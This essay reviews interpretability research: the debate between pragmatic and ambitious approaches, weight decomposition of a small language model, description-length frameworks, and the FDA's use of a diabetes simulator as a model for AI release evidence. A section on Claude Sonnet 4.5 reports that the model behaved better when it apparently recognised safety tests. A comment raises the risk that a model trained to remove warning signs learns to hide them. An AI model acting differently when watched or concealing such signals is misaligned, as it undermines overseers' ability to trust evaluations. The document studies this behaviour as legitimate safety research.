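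DeepMind's change of priorities went beyond SAEs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, describes how the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and chose problems where researchers can measure success with current models. The team's reasons include the persistent errors of SAEs and the fact that networks compensate for removed parts. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, so explaining how they produce a single word covers less of what they do.

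Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that testing a model's behaviour is like looking for a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can show many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on very different future models if people know why it works.

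Gao's main evidence is that explanations of small models are getting shorter and more rigorous. A 2022 explanation of how a model identifies indirect objects involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. Gao's team trained new models designed to have simpler circuits, and could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The circuits still worked when the team set everything outside them to its average over the whole training text, a harder test than using the average over similar prompts.

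These explanations are much better than the attribution graphs on the tests of length and intervention. But they explain models that were built to be easy to explain, and Gao accepts that the approach can't itself scale to the most capable models. Gao hopes it will reveal patterns that help with larger models, and mentions other approaches, such as splitting up a network's weights instead of its activity. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest available measures.

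A comment under Gao's post argues that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter worries that if developers rely on simple signals and train a model to remove a warning sign, the model may learn to hide the sign. A fuller explanation might help them correct the cause.

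A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is a good reason for some people to keep working on complete explanations, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular explanation now. The two sides are closer on how to make that decision. DeepMind's team accepts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a measure of success, even when the only aim is to understand the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both posts, argues that each side is partly right and proposes a third approach.

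The disagreement was still open in November 2026, when Barez, Wu and colleagues listed pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six directions in the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and that when anyone needs a mechanistic explanation is still an open problem. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. Attribution graphs carry this risk because people can read them only after removing most of their contents, and the simplified diagram looks equally convincing whether or not the missing parts matter.

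## Splitting a language model's weights into simple parts

A network's weights produce the activity that features describe. Leo Gao mentioned splitting up the weights as another route to a fuller explanation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain 28 million of those parameters, but not the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

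Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rewrites each matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product is a rank-one matrix, like the change ROME makes to edit a fact. When activity x arrives, the part uvᵀ measures how much of the pattern v is in x and outputs that amount of u. Δ is a small remainder.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, the matrix that leaves a pair of numbers unchanged can be split into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It can also be split into a part that outputs the average of the two numbers twice and a part that adds half their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, so the researchers needed some way to choose.

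### Four requirements

VPD looks for parts that meet four requirements:

1. The parts must add up to the original weights. This rules out a substitute network that gives similar outputs by other means, which is a risk when researchers replace MLPs with features.
2. As few parts as possible should matter for any one input. This rules out arbitrary splits, such as cutting every weight into ten equal shares, which would make every part necessary all the time.
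3. The output must stay the same when any combination of the other parts is missing, completely or partly. This rules out parts that only look unimportant because they cancel out.
4. Each part should be simple. This rules out declaring the whole network to be a single part.

Parts can cancel each other out. For example, one part might raise the score for "her" by five while another lowers it by five. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

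During training, a second network gives every part an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers then multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays unchanged and one with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. They choose some of these numbers at random and others by adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the numbers step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training changes the parts and the second network to reduce the resulting errors.

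Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some rank-one parts, though simple to state, did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the pattern they read had a positive or negative sign. They therefore added a penalty of roughly n × log₂(1 + n) for a part that matters on n tokens. For a part that matters on 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about 9,970. If that part does two jobs, on 500 tokens each, splitting it in two lowers the total to about 8,970. The researchers justify the logarithm in terms of description length, arguing that a part that matters more often has to be stored more precisely because rounding it would spoil more outputs.

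### A lookup table that passes every test but one

Bushnaq and colleagues show why the removal requirement is necessary by describing a deliberately useless decomposition. It has a made-up part for each input in the training data, which produces the right output by itself and is marked as important for that input only. One more part, never marked as important, makes the parts add up to the original weights.

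The outputs are perfect, the parts add up to the network, and only one part matters at a time. Each input's description is also short, since picking one part out of a million takes only 20 bits. But someone could make up these parts without looking inside the network. They are a list of answers, so they don't show how the network works or help with a new input.

A network with a single weight shows why the lookup table fails the removal test. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2, and we study it on three inputs. The lookup table has one part equal to 2 for each input and a fourth part equal to −4, so the parts add up to 2. Only the first part is supposed to matter for the first input, so the network should still multiply by 2 whichever other parts we remove. It does if we remove all of them or none. But if we keep only the first and second parts, the network multiplies by 4, and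 if we also keep the third, it multiplies by 6. Six of the eight possible combinations of the other parts give the wrong answer. A decomposition passes if it has just one part, equal to 2, that matters for every input.

Minimum description length would also rule out the lookup table, as long as the description includes the bits needed to store the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues leave these bits out of one of their formulas, as researchers often do with dictionaries of features. But the bits are negligible only when the set of parts is fixed, and the lookup table gains a new part with every input.

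The removal test also discourages a method from replacing one general part with many narrow ones, which is a milder version of the problem. VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts when allowed anywhere from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders, which replace MLPs with features, used nearly all the features they were given, however many there were. In the smaller set of transcoder features, 57% had more than one close match in a set eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

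### How much the parts explain

The main decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 mattered at a typical token. Those 205 parts contain at most 790,000 numbers, so describing a single prediction takes less than 3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices contain.

The complete set of parts is not clearly shorter, because 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. The network used to identify which parts matter is larger still, with roughly 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model. Researchers can use its selections without understanding the network, because they can check them by removing parts. But they need it, or something like it, to find the short description of a new input.

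Keeping only the parts that VPD marks as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the parts it marks as unimportant still account for a good deal of what the model learned.

The researchers first found that VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, regardless of how they counted the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both to match the final output, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

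However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Each had been trained on input from the original network, and when they received input already altered by the earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3. Transcoders trained on altered input also failed when given input from the original network, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's results hardly changed between the two conditions. I think this consistency matters more than the difference in loss, because an account of what each layer does should not depend on which other layers researchers have replaced.

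VPD can also split up attention, which attribution graphs copy without explaining. Most of the attention parts are spread over several heads. One pair of parts seems to make each token attend to the tokens just before it. When the researchers removed one of the two parts, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other parts of the same kind had no noticeable effect.

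### Removing parts to do harm

To test the finished decomposition, the researchers again used an optimiser to search for harmful removals among the parts marked as unimportant. They measured the damage with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra message length needed to encode the next token using the damaged model's probabilities instead of the original's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

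| Steps of searching for harmful removals | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most about 10.8. The final result is therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the optimiser could remove only parts that were not supposed to matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect resistance would be too strict, because a network can hold more small mechanisms than it has neurons, and the inactive ones add a little noise. If 1,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3. An optimiser that removes the half with negative effects raises it to about 5. Proofs about small networks have the same problem.

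To limit this effect, the researchers made the optimiser use the same removals on all 128 passages in a batch, since removals that exploit noise in one passage are unlikely to work on the others. The scores in the table come from this restricted test, so noise is a less likely explanation for them. The researchers say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and that they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs.

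Goodfire's *Paper Summary* states that if parts add up to the network, are simple, seldom matter and still behave like the original, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The parts found so far meet the last condition only when tested with a weak search for failures. Training VPD again from a different random start gives rather different parts. The directions that parts read and write had a similarity of about 0.5 to their closest matches from another run, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.13 before training and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

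### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers searched for the parts responsible in two ways. One search was for a small set of parts that still produces "her" with everything else switched off. The other also required the set to produce "her" when harmful combinations of the remaining parts were active.

| Probability of "her" | 6 parts | 150 parts |
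|---|---|---|
| All other parts switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts in a harmful combination | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the next token through attention. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also produce "her" after "The lady lost". Removing only the part that delivers the information about "princess" changes the full model's top prediction to "his".

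These results support the explanation, but the six parts are only some of the computation. They give "her" a higher probability than the model does, because the parts that favour other words are missing. The 150-part version includes many more of the parts that support or compete with this prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150, so their readable explanation covers only a small fraction of the set that passed the harder test.

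Another prompt, "< u , v", shows how switching everything else off can mislead. The full model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing what the second layer's attention contributes at the last token lowers this to 0.015, so that contribution matters. But when the researchers removed it from the set of parts they had found for this prompt and switched everything else off, the probability stayed at almost 1. When they used harmful combinations of the other parts instead of switching them all off, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because most methods for finding circuits don't include a search for harmful combinations.

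### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one of its parts. This part, in the third layer, is active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

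The researchers compared the manual edit with fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix. With 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers call their example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model has a few specialised parts.

The edit is still better evidence about the mechanism than a successful ROME edit, because the researchers knew when the part was active and could predict which text the edit would change. But they replaced the part's original output, so the edit doesn't test their account of what the part originally did.

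### What should be short?

A zipped file is a short description of all the weights. SAEs give short descriptions of activity, and VPD gives short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and they acknowledge that none of these quite provides one. They call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for that of the computation.

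The two can differ a lot. A matrix that passes on 768 numbers unchanged does something very simple, but it takes at least 768 rank-one parts to build. Conversely, a single rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs. Parts also affect one another inside the MLPs. Suppose one part contributes 4 to a neuron and another contributes −3, and the neuron turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1, although the parts alone would give 4 and 0. A list of parts doesn't summarise how thousands of neurons combine them, and neither do VPD's graphs. The graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given input but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

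The researchers say they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Their penalties for rank and frequency are guesses that worked reasonably well.

Even a description of the weights can suit different readers. Some mechanisms involve several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to group parts by minimising

Σ s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here k is the number of groups, s is how often a group matters, and r is the number of rank-one parts in it. A reader who already has the full list of groups needs log₂ k bits to identify one. For a reader who has no list and wants to understand one prediction, the group's contents must be described in full, and α × r represents the length of that description. The constant α sets how much weight this second term gets.

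Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two single parts each matter on 1,000 tokens. If they always matter on the same tokens, merging them saves 1,000 names, or about 13,300 bits. If they never matter on the same token, merging them saves no names, and the reader has to look at an irrelevant part 2,000 times. The best grouping therefore depends on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups, since most parts made sense by themselves.

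### A floor under faithfulness

MDL minimises the combined length of an explanation and its corrections. In a framework published in May 2026, Gauderis and colleagues instead fix a minimum level of faithfulness, which limits the corrections, and then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it. They call an explanation's length its complexity.

Their reason is that a trained network, unlike a set of measurements, contains no noise. When someone fits a curve to measurements, the sum discourages them from treating random errors as a pattern. A network's weights specify exactly what it does, so every difference between it and the explanation is a fault in the explanation. The user can decide how much error to accept.

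The choice can change which explanation wins, as three imaginary ones show:

| Explanation | Complexity (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Medium | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Rough | 20 | 200 | 220 |

The medium explanation has the smallest sum. But a user who can accept at most 60 bits of corrections must choose the detailed one, and a user who can accept 250 should choose the rough one. An explanation can have the smallest sum because it is short, even if it makes more errors than the user can accept. VPD's training has this weakness, because it minimises a weighted sum of penalties for inaccuracy and for using too many parts.

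Gauderis and colleagues also apply the floor to each component of the explanation, as well as to the final output. A reader should be able to rebuild a component from its explanation to within the permitted error. Describing the component as "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test. The user can choose where to measure the error, for example only on inputs that matter for a task, or on the results of interventions. If the user needs only sums beginning with 57, a rule that fails on exactly those sums falls below the floor, however short it is.

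Complexity is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. VPD found attention parts that respond to phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". Linguists call these existential and expletive constructions, so a short label is enough for them, but most other people would need examples.

The framework therefore divides complexity into the information needed to describe the components and their connections, which a computer can calculate, and the information needed to relate the components to ideas the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues calculate the first part for a small imaginary network that identifies an animal and its colour. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. Describing the network as one large table takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as separate components takes 1,824, and removing an unnecessary link between the animal and colour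 calculations reduces this to 1,744.

The last step saves 80 bits, but the whole explanation would have become longer if the resulting components had taken a reader 100 more bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues assume that separating animal from colour makes nothing harder to understand. That assumption is reasonable in this case, but someone would have to check it for a real network.

They suggest avoiding this check by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. They prove that, with such a code, any change that shortens the description of the network never lengthens the whole explanation. But the proof assumes that researchers already have such a code. Designing one is difficult because they would first have to find out which structures people find easier to interpret, and the paper reports no experiments with readers. Its code for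 the animal network uses 8 bits for every weight, whether or not anyone could say what that weight is for.

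## When a model has been trusted: a diabetes simulator and AI release reviews

Gauderis and colleagues let the user of an explanation decide how much error is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made such a decision in January 2008, when it accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of some systems that control insulin. The model is now called the UVA/Padova simulator, after the universities of Virginia and Padova.

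People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that helps the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. Too much glucose damages the body over years, while too little, called hypoglycaemia, can make someone lose consciousness within hours. An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, and a program called the controller uses the readings to set the rate of an insulin pump. A bad controller could give a fatal dose, so nobody wants to test a new controller on people first.

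### A patient described by 26 numbers

The simulator divides the body's glucose into two pools. One is the blood, together with tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other is slower tissues such as muscle. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the equations, which in simplified notation are

dG/dt = (liver production + absorption from food) − (use by the brain and red blood cells + loss in urine) − k₁G + k₂T

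dT/dt = k₁G − k₂T − U

where G is the glucose in the first pool and T the glucose in the second. The k terms describe movement between the pools, and U is the rate at which the slower tissues use glucose:

U = (V₀ + V₁X) × T/(K + T)

This is Michaelis and Menten's formula, except that the top speed rises with the action of insulin, X. That action lags behind the amount of insulin in the blood, I:

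dX/dt = p × (I − I₀ − X)

where I₀ is the resting level of insulin. If p were 0.03 per minute, for example, a sudden rise in insulin would take about 23 minutes to reach half its full effect. A controller that reacts to high glucose after a meal may therefore keep adding insulin while the earlier doses have yet to act.

Further equations describe the stomach, the gut, the liver and the movement of insulin from the skin to the blood. The full model has 26 free parameters, compared with more than 1,900 in the first whole-cell model. Each virtual patient is a list of 26 values, and the most important ones set how strongly the liver and other tissues respond to insulin.

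*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Most earlier diabetes simulators could predict only the average result for a population, but a controller that suits the average patient may harm one who is unusually sensitive to insulin. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large, varied set of virtual patients would represent such differences better than a small animal trial. They also simulated the errors of three commercial sensors and the delays of two insulin pumps.

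### What the FDA accepted

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the virtual patients against three kinds of clinical data: the range of insulin correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose), glucose records from children in a clinical study, and records from adults in experiments that deliberately lowered their glucose. They report that the simulator reproduced all three, but give no error figures. They checked the simulated sensor more precisely. Its errors were within 10 milligrams per decilitre 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients.

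Researchers could also use the simulator to test situations too dangerous to try on a person. In one, a faulty pump emptied its reservoir at 150 units of insulin an hour. In a virtual patient very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 to 70, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. By then, the pump would have delivered about twice the insulin the average virtual adult needs in a day.

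Another simulation tested a controller that combined integral feedback, which *E. coli* also uses, with responses to the current glucose level and its rate of change. The controller tended to give too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours after a meal. Researchers had seen the same problem in real patients with a similar controller, which is some evidence that the simulator can expose a bad design.

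In April 2008, the FDA allowed a clinical trial of a new controller on the basis of simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues stressed that good results in the simulator did not guarantee good results in patients, and that simulation was a prerequisite for clinical trials but not a replacement for them. They also said it was premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, because the agency had accepted it only for certain experiments that come before trials in people.

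Their account does not make clear a weakness in the evidence. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, reliable data on how the parameters vary from person to person existed only for adults without diabetes. The modellers assumed that the parameters varied together in the same way in people with diabetes, then changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the liver's resting glucose production. They changed the averages again to make the virtual children and adolescents, who were two-thirds of the virtual patients.

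### Too few dangerous lows

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent when researchers tested controllers on people than in the simulator. This error was serious because it made controllers look safer than they were. However, the FDA had accepted the simulator only as a step towards supervised trials, and those trials revealed the problem.

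The modellers updated the simulator in 2013. In the new version, insulin acts more strongly on the tissues as glucose falls below its resting level. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 to match recent trials. They then compared the simulator with 96 after-meal glucose records from 24 patients, and this time the frequency of hypoglycaemia matched well. The FDA accepted the changes.

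Even then, the acceptance covered only what happens after a single meal. A virtual patient's parameters stayed fixed, although a real person's response to insulin changes during the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal therefore produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but Dalla Man and colleagues warned that the results would not be realistic. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to a full day, including the rise in glucose that many patients have at night. The simulator described in *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* still did not include exercise, so a controller that did well in it could still fail when a patient exercised.

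To be useful, the simulator had to be accurate about how glucose responds to food and insulin under stated conditions, but it did not have to be complete. Every dose of insulin is an intervention, so the comparisons with patients tested intervention as well as prediction. As far as the published accounts show, the simulator's shortness played no part in the decision to trust it.

### Evidence in proportion to the harm

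Ten years after the FDA's decision, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a general standard for judging models of medical devices. The two Vs stand for verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real world well enough. The FDA (2023) issued guidance that is based on the same approach and defines a model's credibility as trust in its ability to predict.

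The first step is to state the question that the model will help answer. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether the device will resist cracking under the worst expected load. The next step is to state the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question.

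The manufacturer then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021, *In silico trials*). BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* reports an example from the FDA's draft guidance on artificial intelligence in drug development. A company uses an AI model to decide which participants in a drug trial are at low risk of a life-threatening side effect and can go home. The model's influence is high because the company bases the decision on nothing else, and an error would be serious because a participant could die at home.

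A riskier use requires better evidence. In a laboratory test of a device, for example, the lowest level of evidence might come from one sample, the next level from several, and the highest from enough samples to draw a statistical conclusion. The manufacturer chooses a level to suit the risk and explains, before collecting the evidence, why it should be sufficient. Afterwards, the manufacturer has to use the actual results to justify relying on the model, including how close the model's predictions come to the safety limit. The guidance does not set a required level of credibility for any particular decision.

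Under the guidance, reproducing the data used to set a model's parameters counts as evidence, but weaker evidence than predicting new data. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed models for testing automated devices in critical care and found that modellers regularly presented a good fit as evidence of credibility. In work on controlling blood pressure and fluids, modellers often adapted existing models for new purposes but rarely checked whether the adapted versions were still valid.

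Even new data may come from conditions unlike those in which people will use the device. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone will change around a hip implant. Engineers might validate it by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, although real patients' bones vary in shape and bear different loads. V&V 40 defines applicability as the relevance of such evidence to the intended use. A test justifies more confidence when its conditions are closer to the context of use.

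Shortness can help a model meet the standard's requirements, but it is not itself required and does not make up for bad predictions. Viceconti and colleagues warn that a more complex or precise model is not necessarily more credible, because it usually needs more parameters, some of them very uncertain, and basic errors become harder to find. A long model can still pass if the evidence is good enough, though collecting that evidence will probably take more work.

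### A language model that recognised its tests

AI companies face a similar decision when they consider releasing a language model. They often publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Most of this evidence is behavioural, meaning that testers put the model in a situation and record what it does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also included evidence from inside the model.

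In a steering experiment, a model that had behaved well in safety tests misbehaved about 8% of the time after researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognising tests. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

The internal evidence showed that the behavioural results deserved less weight than they would have had alone. Anthropic still released the model and described it as its most aligned so far, but acknowledged an urgent need for more realistic tests.

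The test situations were designed to tempt the model, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often it misbehaves for ordinary users. Subtracting a direction could also cause bad behavior by disturbing the model in other ways. But the subtraction may not have removed every sign of recognition, in which case the true effect could be larger. The experiment shows that altering a small part of the model's activity could change its conduct in these tests, but it doesn't explain how the model decides what to do.

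### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, would want much more than this. They argue that methods for explaining single decisions, such as highlighting the part of an image that mattered most, don't give an understanding of how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires that understanding because a system may meet inputs unlike any that people have tested, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test.

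Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. The same weakness could be disastrous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed it. Highlighting the label as important wouldn't explain it. The explanation is that some neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once researchers knew about these neurons, they could easily predict what a misleading label would do.

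The example shows that looking inside a network can reveal dangers that ordinary tests miss, but I don't think it shows that safety requires understanding the whole network. The researchers explained the failure by finding one property of some neurons, and most of CLIP remained unexplained. The diabetes simulator is also a counterexample to the idea that people must understand a whole system before they rely on a model of it. Its makers lacked the data to describe how insulin sensitivity changes during the day, but the FDA still accepted it for single meals.

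Kästner and Crook's argument is stronger for failures that nobody has thought of. The FDA could limit the simulator's use because its makers knew which processes they had left out. A partial explanation of a language model doesn't come with a list of what it omits, so its users can't tell whether the unexplained part contains something that matters. This is a good reason to want a fuller explanation, although today's methods are far from providing one.

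Barez and colleagues' survey treats interpretability as one method among many and discusses how to combine it with behavioural tests. This position fits the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, where the model scored well on behavioural tests but an intervention inside it gave a reason to doubt the score. Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone. Kästner and Crook also describe interpretability as a complement to testing, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of a system people need to explain.

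### Judging the internal evidence

A company that uses internal evidence to decide whether to release a model needs a way to judge how good that evidence is. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating it on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts said to matter most have the largest effects? | Correlation between importance scores and the effects of interventions |
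| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers remove them |
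| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much it improves their predictions on new inputs |

The survey argues that no single dimension is enough. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly concerns causal validity. For experiments that remove parts of a model, the survey recommends also removing randomly chosen parts of the same size for comparison, since almost any large enough disturbance can spoil the model's behaviour. It also recommends measuring specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If an intervention changed misbehaviour by eight percentage points and two unrelated behaviours by one point each, its specificity would be 8/10, or 0.8.

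A good score can still mislead. The survey measures sufficiency as

performance with only the identified parts active / performance of the full model

For the six parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found behind the prediction of "her", this ratio is 0.895/0.586, or about 1.5. That looks excellent, but the prediction collapsed when harmful combinations of the other parts were active. The survey's sufficiency test would not reveal this failure, because it sets everything outside the explanation to fixed reference values.

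The survey doesn't include shortness among its five dimensions either. Its closest recommendation is to consider, for explanations in the form of circuits, the trade-off between how few parts they use and how much they explain. A long explanation could do well on human interpretability if it helped people predict a model's behaviour, and one that didn't help would score zero however short it was.

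Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. Their protocol starts by specifying the model, the layers, the behaviour of interest and clear criteria for success. Unlike V&V 40, it doesn't require users to weigh the harm of a wrong decision before choosing how much evidence to collect. That step would be worth adding, because an explanation good enough for choosing the next experiment may not be good enough for deciding whether to release a model to millions of people.

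### Why the medical standard is hard to transfer

V&V 40's steps would be useful for AI releases, but some are much harder to carry out. The FDA's guidance on devices applies only to models based on physical or biological mechanisms and does not cover standalone machine-learning models. For the diabetes simulator, the context of use was a meal of known size, a particular kind of sensor and pump, and a blood glucose level that doctors could measure. A language model's users can type anything, and the model may run other software for them. Even if a company restricts the uses it sells the model for, it can't list in advance everything people will ask.

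It is difficult to judge whether a test of a language model is close to real use, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests. With a diabetes simulator, someone can compare a 50-gram test meal with a 70-gram dinner and has good reason to expect similar chemistry. With AI models, inputs that look alike to a person can produce different results. An apple with a label on it looks almost the same to a person as one without, but CLIP can classify the two differently.

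A patient's cells also respond to insulin in much the same way whether or not a researcher is testing a controller, whereas a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, 1,000 more tests of the same kind would make the estimate of its behaviour in tests more precise but add little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. In V&V 40's terms, the tests would have poor applicability. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests can improve applicability, as can making the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

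Unlike the simulator's makers, AI developers can experiment on the actual system instead of a stand-in. But researchers found the simulator's most dangerous error only when they compared its predictions with what happened to patients in supervised trials. The closest equivalent for a language model is to release it to a limited group, monitor it, and compare how it behaves there with how it behaved in tests. That comparison would miss failures that occur only in rare situations or that users and monitors don't notice.
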